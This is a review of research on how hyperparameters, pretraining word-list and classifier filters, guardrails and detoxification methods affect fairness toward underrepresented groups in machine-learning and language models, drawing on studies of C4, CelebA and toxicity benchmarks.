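On CelebA, the five best average-loss settings all used the strong penalty of 0.1. The best had a worst-group error of about 20%, far below the 62% in the 2019 experiment with the same penalty. The two experiments also differed in learning rate and stopping rule, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty. Still, it suggests that average-loss training can do much better for small groups than it did in the 2019 table if someone searches for settings that suit those groups.

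### When the fairness measure decides the answer

Studies also disagree about the fairness of models that are too simple for their data. In *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, Perrone and colleagues searched for settings that gave accurate models within a fairness limit, and found that stronger regularisation went with fairer models. In *Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning*, Blanzeisky and Cunningham (2021) found that stronger regularisation made models less fair.

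They measured underestimation, which is the number of people in the disadvantaged group for whom the model predicts a good outcome, divided by the number who actually have one. In the first loan example, 50 members of group B would repay and the model approved 40, so the score is 0.8. A score of 1 means the totals match, and a lower score means the model predicts too few good outcomes for the group.

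The experiments used synthetic data on 5,000 university applicants, half of them from a disadvantaged group, with IQ scores, SAT scores and admission decisions. They varied the regularisation of four kinds of model, and each result is the median of 20 runs. Underestimation got worse as regularisation grew stronger, but it is hard to say by how much because the results appear only in graphs. The two groups were the same size, but admitted applicants from the disadvantaged group were relatively rare, and a heavily regularised model tends to miss what distinguishes them.

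Both findings can be true because they use different measures of fairness. Suppose a university admits 30% of applicants, and the penalty is so heavy that the model gives everyone a 30% chance of admission. With a threshold of 50%, the model rejects everybody. The demographic parity gap is then zero, and so is the equalized odds difference, since no group has any true or false positives. But the underestimation score is also zero, which is the worst possible value. Perrone and colleagues also required their models to be accurate, so this extreme case cannot be the whole explanation. It does show why anyone who claims that "more regularisation is fairer" needs to state the measure.

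A penalty can also help every group when the model would otherwise fit noise. In *Elastic Representation*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025) created data from three training environments and tested the model on a fourth left out of training, which we can think of as a new group. The table shows the mean squared error over 50 trials.

| Penalty | Training data | New data, same environments | Unseen environment |
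|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0009 | 29.3 | 63.9 |
| L2 | 0.10 | 3.6 | 13.6 |
| L1 | 0.22 | 3.3 | 12.8 |
| L1 and L2 | 0.17 | 3.2 | 11.8 |

Without a penalty, the model fitted the training data almost perfectly and failed on all other data. Each penalty removed most of the error, and the penalties differed little compared with the variation between trials. L1 set the weights of 68% of the misleading features and 49% of the useful ones to zero. With both penalties, the figures were 56% and 35%. A penalty helped the unseen group more than the familiar ones, at least in absolute terms, because the unpenalised model relied on patterns that did not carry over. The opposite happened in the clinic example, where the penalty removed a pattern that a small group needed.

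### Pruning and privacy noise

Pruning also limits what a network can fit, and Blanzeisky and Cunningham regard its effects as directly related to those of regularisation. In the experiments described earlier, pruning raised errors on underrepresented subgroups, although later bias scores both rose and fell. The penalty experiments suggest that the effect of pruning might also depend on the training objective. With reweighting, small networks did better than large ones on the worst group. However, those networks were small from the start, and removing weights from a large trained network may have a different effect.

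Differential privacy protects individual records. The most common way to train a model with it is to calculate how each record in a batch would change the weights, scale down any change whose L2 norm is above a limit, add up the changes and then add random noise. If the limit is 1, three people from a small group can move the total by at most 3, while 200 people from a large group can move it by up to 200. The noise is the same for both, so it obscures the small group's contribution more. Scaling down also has the most effect on records that the model gets badly wrong, which often come from groups with few examples. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov reported in 2019 that this kind of training reduced accuracy more for underrepresented groups. In one test, a gender classifier lost more accuracy on black people's faces than on white people's.

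### Searching for fairer settings

If settings affect disparities, developers can include fairness in the search they already run for good settings. Perrone and colleagues did this with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to decide which settings to try next. They reported that changing the settings alone produced accurate and fair models that were competitive with those from specialised fairness methods. Tan and colleagues found that most specialised methods did not clearly beat training that minimises average loss with carefully chosen settings.

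The search does not always help much. When Blanzeisky and Cunningham included underestimation in theirs, the improvement was only 2%, so they added artificial records instead. For example, they copied rejected applicants from the disadvantaged group and changed the label to "admitted". This worked better, but adding too many such records made the model predict more good outcomes for the group than there were.

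A fairness-aware search also needs group labels, though not necessarily for the whole training set. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for average-loss training and by 10.4 to 24.4 points across all seven methods. For six of the seven, the drop was larger than the 10.9-point gap between the best and worst methods when the search used group labels. A team with a limited labelling budget may therefore do better to label groups in the held-out data than in the training data.

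Searches can also take a lot of computing time. Tan and colleagues tried 100 to 200 settings for each method and data set and used more than 10,000 hours on A100 processors, even though their main image model was small. A similar search would be impractical for a large language model, because even one full training run is very expensive.

### From experiments to systems in use

Changing one setting while holding the rest fixed helps identify causes, but developers who strengthen the weight penalty will probably adjust the learning rate as well, because the best value of one depends on the other. Sagawa and colleagues left CelebA out of their most detailed test of penalty strengths because each strength would have needed its own learning rate. An experiment without retuning may exaggerate the harm from a penalty, since it compares a well-tuned model with a badly tuned one.

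The choice of data also limits what we can infer. Waterbirds has a strong artificial link between bird and background, and many methods improved both accuracy and fairness on it. Tan and colleagues found such gains much harder to achieve on the data sets about people, and they warn against relying on Waterbirds as evidence about fairness. The CelebA tasks do involve people, but misjudging someone's hair doesn't affect decisions such as whether they get a loan.

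The skin data sets are closer to real use, but an AUC gap between age groups does not measure how many cancers a clinic would miss. That number depends on the threshold for referring a patient, which patients come to the clinic and whether doctors notice the model's mistakes. A penalty that changes the AUC gap by half a point could have no effect on referrals, or a noticeable one if many patients score close to the threshold. Researchers would have to follow decisions about actual patients to find out.

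## Audits of the text that word lists and filters remove

In the penalty experiments, the groups at most risk were usually those with few training examples. Developers of language models can shrink a group's share of the data further when they run web text through pretraining filters, which are rules or classifiers that remove text before the model learns from it. Researchers audit a filter by comparing the text before and after filtering.

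### The word list behind C4

The best-studied filter is the one used to build C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues built C4 at Google to train the language model T5, and described it in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). They started with the April 2019 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that consists largely of menus, error messages and duplicate text. They kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, and dropped pages that had fewer than five sentences or contained a curly bracket, which is usually a sign of computer code. They also removed any page that contained even one word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words", which has over 400 entries.

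Engineers at Shutterstock, a company that sells stock images, wrote that list for a different purpose, which was to keep certain words out of the suggestions that customers see while typing a search. In their notes to *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), they say they chose the words by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" They call the choice subjective because the answer varies between cultures and languages, and they invite other people to add words. The list now exists in 28 languages.

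Leaving a word out of Shutterstock's search suggestions does little harm. The word "sex" is on the list, but a customer who wants a picture for a sex-education leaflet can still type it in full. In C4, which is used to train language models, the same entry removes the whole of every sex-education page that uses the word.

In *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, Orr reports a 2022 interview with one of C4's creators about why the team used the list. None of the nine engineers who developed T5 was responsible for the data or felt able to define harmful web content. Because they wanted to make C4 public, Google's lawyers ruled out using the company's own copy of the web, and Google would not let them publish an exclusion list of their own. Using an existing list also let the engineers keep their own opinions out of the data and leave the definition of harmful content to somebody else. The creator called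 it "the best bad option", and described the loss of text by and about marginalised people as "somewhat expected but not intended".

The engineers did not aim to exclude any group, but they had some idea that they might. Borrowing the list still involved a value judgement, because they took Shutterstock's judgement about search suggestions and used it to decide which text to remove, a use Shutterstock had not considered.

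### Removing a page for one word

A rule that removes whole pages can turn a small difference in vocabulary into a large difference in what survives. Suppose that listed words make up a fraction $p$ of a group's writing and occur independently of each other. The chance that a text of $n$ words contains at least one of them is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Length of text | One listed word in 10,000 | One listed word in 1,000 |
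|---|---|---|
| 20 words (a sentence) | 0.2% | 2% |
| 500 words | 5% | 39% |
| 2,000 words | 18% | 86% |

The two groups in this example differ by only nine words in every 10,000. If the filter deleted single sentences, one group would lose 0.2% of its text and the other 2%. If it deleted whole 500-word pages, they would lose 5% and 39%. For the word "Javascript", which appears in many warnings about browser settings, the C4 team deleted only the line containing it. They could have done the same for the listed words.

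The formula overestimates the share of pages removed when listed words cluster, as swear words often do. If they always appeared in groups of five, filtering would remove only about 1% and 10% of 500-word pages at the same overall frequencies.

Long pages are more likely to be removed than short ones because they have more chances to include a listed word. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, found that C4's word list cut the corpus from 395 million pages to 365 million (7.6%), and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion (21%). Removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages that remained.

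### What the list removed from C4

Google's lawyers had stopped the C4 team from publishing the data, so the team released only the code for recreating it, which costs thousands of dollars to run. Dodge and colleagues produced one version of C4 with all the filters and another with every filter except the word list. The word list alone removed the pages that appear only in the second version.

Dodge et al. (2021) took a random sample of 100,000 pages removed from the C4 dataset and sorted them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Some of the rest contained hate speech, while others were about medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. The other 69% of pages were not necessarily harmless, since a cluster about gaming may well include abusive posts.

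Dodge and colleagues next estimated which variety of English each page used, because they considered it unrealistic and ethically questionable to guess who had written it. They used a model that Blodgett and two colleagues had trained in 2016 on 60 million tweets, together with the location of each tweet and census data on race and ethnicity. The model gives the probability that a text belongs to each of four categories, and Dodge and colleagues assigned each page to the most probable one.

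| Category of English | Pages that the list removed | Share of the pages left in C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

If every page had 500 words and the words were independent, the rates of 6.2% and 42% would correspond to about one listed word in 7,800 and one in 920. The invented example above was therefore fairly close to the real case.

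The overall removal rate barely reflects this disparity. It would have risen by less than 0.1 percentage points if the list had removed every African American English page instead of 42% of them.

But the list explains only a small part of why C4 contains so little African American English. Without it, the share would have been about 0.11% (one page in 900) instead of 0.07%, a large relative increase in a very small amount of text. The main causes must be what people publish on the web, what Common Crawl collects, how the other filters work or how well the model recognises the dialect.

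The dialect model may also affect the 42% figure. The list contains a reclaimed slur that some Black speakers use among themselves, and Dodge and colleagues note that people find it less offensive in that setting. The filter removes every page containing that word, and the model is probably more likely to label such a page African American English. The disparity would still be real, since people who write in the dialect do lose those pages, but the removal rate for African American English pages without the word could be much lower.

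Dodge and colleagues also searched for mentions of identity with 22 patterns covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. They measured each pattern's link with removal using pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if unrelated. The link was strongest for "lesbian", "gay", "bisexual", "homosexual" and "heterosexual". Since "heterosexual" is among them, the list seems to remove discussion of sexuality in general. Gay and bisexual people still lose more from this, because writers seldom mention that someone is heterosexual.

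They then read a sample of 50 removed pages. Of the pages that mentioned "lesbian", 22% were not offensive or sexual, compared with 36% of those that mentioned "gay". Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. If the sample included 50 pages for each word, the true shares could plausibly be 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and 24% to 50% for "gay". Most of the removed pages with these words were what the list is supposed to catch. Whether that justifies removing the others depends on how much a developer values keeping a page on marriage law compared with removing two or three pornographic ones.

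Dodge and colleagues recommend that developers stop using word lists to filter web text. They argue that models trained on C4 will do worse on text from and about minorities, but an audit of the data can't test that.

### The case for filtering

Raffel and colleagues trained the same model on C4 with and without their filters, and the model trained on the filtered text scored higher on all seven benchmarks. It scored 80.9 against 78.8 on SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, and 71.4 against 68.0 on SuperGLUE, a set of harder language tasks. But they didn't test the word list separately, so the whole improvement could have come from deleting menus and duplicates. Dodge and colleagues found that the other filters had already cut the collection from 1.1 billion pages to 395 million before the list removed anything.

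The better argument for the list is that Common Crawl contains pornography and hate speech, which a developer may reasonably not want a model to learn from. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that the list helps. Three native speakers of African American Language, the paper's name for African American English, judged pages from versions of C4 made with and without the list, and inappropriate and stereotyping texts were more common without it. Even with the list, the annotators judged 28.9% of the texts in the dialect inappropriate for a language model to produce, and thought that 24.5% reinforced stereotypes. These figures are rough, because the annotators hardly agreed on what was inappropriate and agreed on stereotypes no more often than by chance.

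Many of the offensive texts that survived contained misspelled swear words or had asterisks in place of letters. The list therefore fails to remove disguised swear words, but does remove text by doctors and lawyers who write a listed word plainly. Orr also cites a Washington Post finding that C4 contains "swastika" more than 72,000 times, although the word is on the list. Perhaps somebody added it after Google filtered the data.

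Lists also take very little computation to run, and anybody can read one and see what it excludes. *Fietje* (2024), which presents a small Dutch language model, publishes its list. Every document containing a listed word was removed from the training data, and the words include "pestkop" (bully), "pleuritis" (pleurisy, an inflammation around the lungs) and "zak" (bag, but also an insult). A Dutch guide to bullying for parents would be removed if it used the word "pestkop". The paper acknowledges that some entries have harmless meanings. The developers accepted the losses because they were further training an existing model rather than training one from scratch, and they plan to add other methods, such as automatic classifiers.

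### Classifiers and African American Language

A classifier can use context, so it could in principle keep the page on pleurisy and remove the insult. Deas and colleagues tested whether automated filters also treat dialects more evenly. They ran 16 filters, including language, toxicity and quality filters, on web texts from RedPajama-v2, a large collection. Thirteen of the 16 gave African American Language lower scores on average than White Mainstream English, so they would be more likely to remove it. Two of the three exceptions were quality filters that used Wikipedia as their example of good text.

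This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Deas and colleagues selected the African American texts with the same tweet-based model that Dodge and colleagues had used, keeping only those to which it gave a probability of at least 0.8. When the three native speakers checked texts from C4, they found features of the dialect in 45% of those with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 31% of those between 0.8 and 0.9 and 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. If the RedPajama-v2 texts were similar, most of the "African American" texts in the test weren't in the dialect, and a quality filter should give lists of search terms low scores.

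The comparison also uses average scores, but a filter in use decides which texts to remove by a threshold. Two groups can have different average scores and still lose the same share of their texts if most of the difference lies well above the threshold. With hundreds of thousands of texts, even a tiny difference in averages will be statistically significant.

In a second experiment, they compared three sources of text: conversations with speakers of the dialect, tweets and hip-hop lyrics. This avoided the labelling problem for the conversations but not for the tweets, which the same tweet-based model had picked out. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the conversations than the other two kinds of text, and 12 were more likely to keep tweets than lyrics. The kind of text clearly matters, but the experiment had no matching conversations, tweets or lyrics in White Mainstream English,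 so it can't separate the effect of dialect from the effect of genre. A more direct test would give each filter the same passage in both dialects.

One result does support the earlier finding about the C4 list. Deas and colleagues used a separate program to detect 17 grammatical features of African American Language, such as leaving out "is" in "he running". Every feature became less frequent after pages were filtered with the list, and leaving out "is", originally the most common feature, became far less common. Because the program detects grammar rather than particular words, the reclaimed slur is unlikely to account for all of the loss. The list also seems to change which kind of African American Language remains, which could affect speakers from some regions or social classes more than others.

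African American Language made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in most of the 12 large collections of training text, but only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which selects educational pages. But keeping more of the pages that the model labels as African American Language wouldn't necessarily represent its speakers better. Among C4 texts with recognisable features of the dialect, the annotators thought 51% were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some were company posts that imitated the dialect to sell something. About 12% of C4's African American Language texts overlapped with hip-hop lyrics, which are part of Black culture but a poor guide to how people talk to a chatbot.

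### Seven filters and the people they remove

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found eight approaches to filtering. Early models such as BERT were trained on trusted sources, mainly Wikipedia and books, and needed no filter for harmful text. Later developers used word lists, toxicity classifiers, lists of banned websites, and quality filters that keep pages resembling a trusted collection. Several published their code, but most recent reports describe the filters vaguely or not at all. The reports on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 do not mention a method for removing harmful text before training, and the report on Google's Gemma names only "heuristics and model-based classifiers". Outsiders can audit public filters, but these may differ from the ones used for the leading models.

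Stranisci and Hardmeier then tested seven public filters on five samples from Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents. They matched people's names in the documents to entries in the public database Wikidata and recorded each person's gender and origin. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for some ethnic minorities in the West, such as African Americans. Each sample had about 128,000 mentions of named people. The table shows the percentage that each filter removed.

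| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase (list of slurs) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API (toxicity) | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| FastText (toxicity) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check (toxicity) | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
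| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

The toxicity classifiers removed far fewer mentions than the C4 list, so fewer mentions of women were lost, but the relative gap between the sexes was larger for two of the three. The C4 list removed Western women 1.8 times as often as Western men, FastText three times as often and profanity-check about four times. Perspective API removed both at nearly the same rate, but it removed hardly anything at the threshold tested. The choice between a list and a classifier thus depends on whether one cares more about how much text women lose or about their share of what remains, though the classifiers remove so little that they would barely change that share.

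These rates are for single sentences, but the C4 rule removes whole pages, so the real rates would be higher. The study also covers only people in Wikidata, who are better known than most and more often Western and male.

Some of the gap between men and women comes from pornography. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which is not among the five most common for Western women in the data as a whole. A developer would expect roughly this from a filter for sexual content, but the list also makes odder mistakes. Its most frequent match was "dick", which is also a man's name, so some of the men it removed may have been named Dick. One of the most frequent matches for the list of slurs was the phrase "married to".

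The filters target different things, so it is hard to call one of them better. The C4 list mostly catches sexual words, and Hatebase catches terms linked with race and misogyny. Even two toxicity classifiers can differ widely in what they flag. The profanity-check classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that FastText flagged.

Quality filters removed many more mentions, and more of men than of women, but they are a poor substitute for harm filters because they kept a larger share of harmful sentences than of sentences overall. The filter based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and over 90% of those that the harm filters had flagged. The filter based on Reddit kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones.

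### Filters and guardrails on gender and region

Developers can also screen text after training with a guardrail, a model that flags or blocks prompts and answers while a chatbot is in use. If a guardrail reacts to the same words as a pretraining filter, text that mentions a group may be screened out at both stages. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues tested four filters and three guardrails on sentences from Common Crawl that mentioned a gender or a region of origin. The guardrails were Llama-Guard from Meta, Qwen3Guard from Alibaba and MD-Judge from academic researchers. The table shows the percentage of sentences that each system flagged.

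| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Hatebase (list of slurs) | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| FastText (toxicity) | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| HateBERT (abusive language) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

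Stranisci and colleagues calculated these rates only for sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so the rates do not show that the C4 list removes three quarters of all sentences about transgender people. In the 2025 study, which started from all sentences with a named person, the same list removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of mentions.

A filter's share of all flagged sentences can differ between groups even when the filter flags sentences about each group at the same rate. Suppose there are 10,000 sentences about each of two groups, and the C4 list flags 200 about each. Other filters flag another 200 sentences about the first group but only 50 about the second. The list then accounts for 50% of the flagged sentences about the first group and 80% of those about the second, although it flags 2% of all sentences about each group.

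The published numbers or their description also contain an error. If at least one of the four filters had flagged each sentence, the four rates for each group would add up to at least 100%. They add up to 101% for transgender mentions but only 77% for cisgender mentions. The cisgender figures probably include some sentences that no filter flagged, which would make the gap look wider than it is.

The direction of the result is more believable than its size. All three guardrails flagged transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones, and women more often than men, although companies and researchers in different countries developed them. Dodge and colleagues' findings about words for sexual orientation are consistent with this. But the systems are not fully independent, since the guardrails agree with the C4 list well beyond chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.25 for Llama-Guard and 0.50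 for the other two (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). If more of the transgender sentences come from sexual pages, every system that reacts to sexual content will flag them more often. To distinguish that explanation from a bias against the word "transgender", researchers would need to compare sentences that differ only in the group they mention.

The pattern doesn't extend to every minority or every system. Hatebase flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones because it has few slurs aimed at transgender people. Llama-Guard and MD-Judge flagged non-binary mentions less often than mentions of men. The FastText classifier flagged transgender and cisgender mentions at similar rates, but the guardrails, which are much newer and larger classifiers, showed a skew like that of the C4 list.

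The most extreme figures in the audit are for Central America. The C4 list flagged 99.3% of sentences about the region, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama-Guard 95.9%, whereas Llama-Guard flagged 26.2% for other regions. Llama-Guard and the C4 list usually agree only weakly, so it would be strange for both to flag almost everything about a region with several countries. Many of the sentences are probably near-copies from a few pages, such as sexual advertisements that name a nationality. The confidence intervals do not account for this possible duplication because they treat every sentence as independent evidence. Until someone counts the distinct pages, the figures are little evidence of how filters treat Central Americans.

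### What human readers would keep

Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to read 500 of the sentences and decide whether to remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged and 91.3% of the text that the guardrails flagged. For example, they would have kept a sentence that the FastText classifier had flagged as toxic, which explained how to examine a wart by scraping off a little skin.

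These rates probably overstate how often the systems are wrong. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, so it contained fewer of the clear cases that all the systems would flag. A sentence can also look harmless on its own when the page around it is harmful. The students gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences, but most answers were "keep", so much of that agreement would have occurred by chance. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.46. Stranisci and colleagues acknowledge that two students at one university can't represent the range of opinion about what is harmful.

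The audit also checked 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, to look for harm the filters miss. Each guardrail classified between 3,921 and 10,800 of them as unsafe. Over two thirds of Llama-Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy, which none of the four filters covers. But the students would have kept nine tenths of what the guardrails flagged, so we can't treat these flags as a count of real harms.

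The students' written reasons show how hard it would be to build a filter that reproduced their decisions. They marked 41 sentences for removal because the sentences treated sex workers as commodities, and 22 for keeping because removal would make sex workers less visible. An advertisement for "camgirls" was in the first group, and one for call girls in Hyderabad was in the second. All three guardrails flagged both advertisements, and none of the four filters flagged either. A developer who wanted to follow the students' judgement would have to write a rule that separated the two, and it isn't obvious what that rule would be.

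## Training experiments on filtered data

An audit can show that a filter removes 42% of one dialect's pages and 6% of another's, but not how a model trained on the remaining pages will behave. To find that out, researchers have to train one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, or compare a model before and after detoxification (any treatment intended to make it produce less toxic text). Two papers from 2021 made such comparisons for different groups, both using models far smaller than today's chatbots.

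### Detoxifying a finished model

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) used four methods to detoxify GPT-2 medium, an OpenAI model with about 350 million weights. One trained the model further on non-toxic online comments. Two others, PPLM and GeDi, steered it away from toxic words as it generated text. The last produced ten continuations of each prompt and kept the one a classifier scored as least toxic. All four relied on comments that people had rated for toxicity.

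The researchers then measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. They measured it on non-toxic tweets in African American English and on White-aligned English equivalents of those tweets, so the content was largely the same. They also collected 1,000 non-toxic tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

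PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minorities. Before detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. As the researchers made GeDi stronger, that ratio rose to almost 400. But perplexity is a harsh measure of GeDi because it becomes nearly infinite at the method's default strength, so human readers' judgements are more informative.

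Crowdworkers compared short continuations from the detoxified and original models, using 50 prompts in African American English and 50 in White-aligned English. They found the detoxified models less toxic, but also worse at staying on topic and matching the prompt's style. Both problems were greater for prompts in African American English. When judging which continuation stayed on topic, crowdworkers preferred GeDi's half as often for those prompts as for White-aligned ones. With so few prompts, the ranking of the four methods is uncertain.

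Xu and colleagues blame the rated comments. Raters who don't know African American English often mistake it for toxic language, and many toxic comments attack minorities, so a classifier learns to treat the dialect and the names of minority groups as signs of toxicity. A pretraining filter that uses such a classifier could have the same fault, but this experiment changed an already trained model rather than filtering its original training text.

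### Filtering the text before training

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and on three filtered versions of it. They made each version by removing documents whose toxicity score from the Perspective API exceeded a threshold. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents, respectively. These filters are strict, since content moderators would normally use a threshold between 0.7 and 0.9.

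For non-toxic prompts, the strongest filter reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts from 44% to 17%. It also raised the loss by 7% on the documents least likely to be toxic and by 34% on those most likely to be. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of how well a model uses long passages of context, fell from 50% to 35%.

The effects also differed by group. Without the extra filter, the loss on Wikipedia sentences about actors was almost the same for women (3.414) and men (3.412), but filtering raised it more for women. The loss started lower on sentences about Hispanic Americans than on those about European Americans (3.46 against 3.68), and it rose more for Hispanic Americans than for any other ethnic group. On tweets, the loss was already higher for African American English than for White-aligned English (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap. The paper shows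 the size of these increases only in a chart.

This is direct evidence that filtering can affect groups unequally, but it does not isolate the effect of the C4 word list, because that list had already removed pages from the baseline version. The strongest filter also discarded 78% of the documents, and the reported comparisons don't include a model trained on a random 22%, which would have shown how much of the damage came from having less text.

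The toxicity measure also has problems. When Welbl and colleagues prompted the standard model with tweets, it produced at least one continuation that was automatically scored as toxic for 72% of prompts in African American English and 59% of those in White-aligned English. After the strongest filtering, the figures were 22% and 14%, a larger relative gap. Human raters saw no clear difference between the dialects before filtering (average toxicity of 0.11 and 0.10) or after it (0.02 and 0.04). Among the filtered model's outputs that the Perspective API rated as toxic, 30% contained the word "gay", compared with 4% for the standard model. A developer who kept filtering until the score stopped improving could end up mostly removing mentions of gay people.

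Loss can miss a bias altogether. Suppose that a developer blocks a model's output whenever it mentions an actress, except for one time in 10,000. The probability of any given text of $n$ tokens then falls by a factor of at most 10,000, and the loss per token rises by at most

$$-\frac{1}{n}\ln\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon=\frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

The model would almost never write about actresses, yet its loss on a 500-token text about them would rise by only about 0.018, roughly a tenth of the increase that the strongest filter caused on the least toxic documents. A large difference in loss between groups is therefore good evidence of bias, but a model with a small difference may still be biased.

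### Toxic output and other abilities

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each to compare ways of choosing training text. They began with a version of C4 made without the word list so they could test both the list and Perspective API filters. They also tried an inverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents.

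| Filter on C4 | Text kept | Toxic replies, non-toxic prompts | Toxic replies, identity prompts | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 41.8% | 3.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Word list | 78.6% | 31.8% | 2.3% | −1.8% | not given |
| Perspective, above 0.5 removed | 75.8% | 30.0% | 1.8% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Perspective, above 0.3 removed | 60.8% | 19.8% | 1.2% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
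| Inverse, below 0.06 removed | 92.2% | 49.6% | 4.8% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

The last two columns show the average change relative to the unfiltered model, after further training on the task. The identity prompts mention gender, race or religion. The word list reduced toxic replies to them by about two fifths, so the people whose text a filter removes may also benefit from it. The list did almost as well as a classifier that kept a similar amount of text, which is surprising because the list is so crude.

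Filtering made models worse at recognising toxic language, by amounts that varied between tests. With the 0.3 threshold, the score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2 on Toxigen, a test of subtle hostility towards minorities, but from 84.2 to 75.6 on the hardest set of hate speech. A moderation tool built on the filtered model might therefore protect minorities less well.

Having less text does not fully explain the weaker question answering, because a filter that kept only the 46% of C4 most like Wikipedia and books improved it by 0.7%. That filter also increased toxic output. Longpre and colleagues recommend that developers prioritise recognising toxicity during pretraining and reduce toxic output later. They mostly trained one model per setting because of the cost, so differences of a percentage point or so could be due to chance. The score for identity prompts averages many identities, so it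 cannot show whether filtering widened the gap between any two.

### Keeping toxic text and correcting the model later

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea of correcting a model after training. They trained models with about a billion weights on the same amount of clean text from C4, and added text from 4chan, a largely unmoderated forum, in proportions from 0% to 25%.

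Researchers often treat a concept as a direction in the space of a model's internal activations. When a model has more concepts than dimensions, directions overlap, and changing one concept disturbs others. Li and colleagues measure the overlap of concept $i$ as $\max_{j\ne i}|v_i\cdot v_j|$, where $v_i$ is the unit vector for concept $i$. In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, a rare feature overlapped less with the others when they added more examples of it. They expected that adding toxic text to the training data would separate toxicity from other concepts in the same way, making it easier to suppress.

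The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Steering shifts some activations away from the toxicity direction while the model generates text. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100.

| Correction | Toxigen, clean | Toxigen, 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean | Real Toxicity Prompts, 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
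| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model before correction but less toxic after every correction. The DPO result is the most relevant to practice, because developers commonly use this method and the two models ended with almost the same loss. Steering is harder to judge, since the strong version damaged the 4chan model more. The 4chan model with medium steering had about the same loss as the clean model with strong steering (2.85 against 2.88). In that comparison, the 4chan model was less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3).

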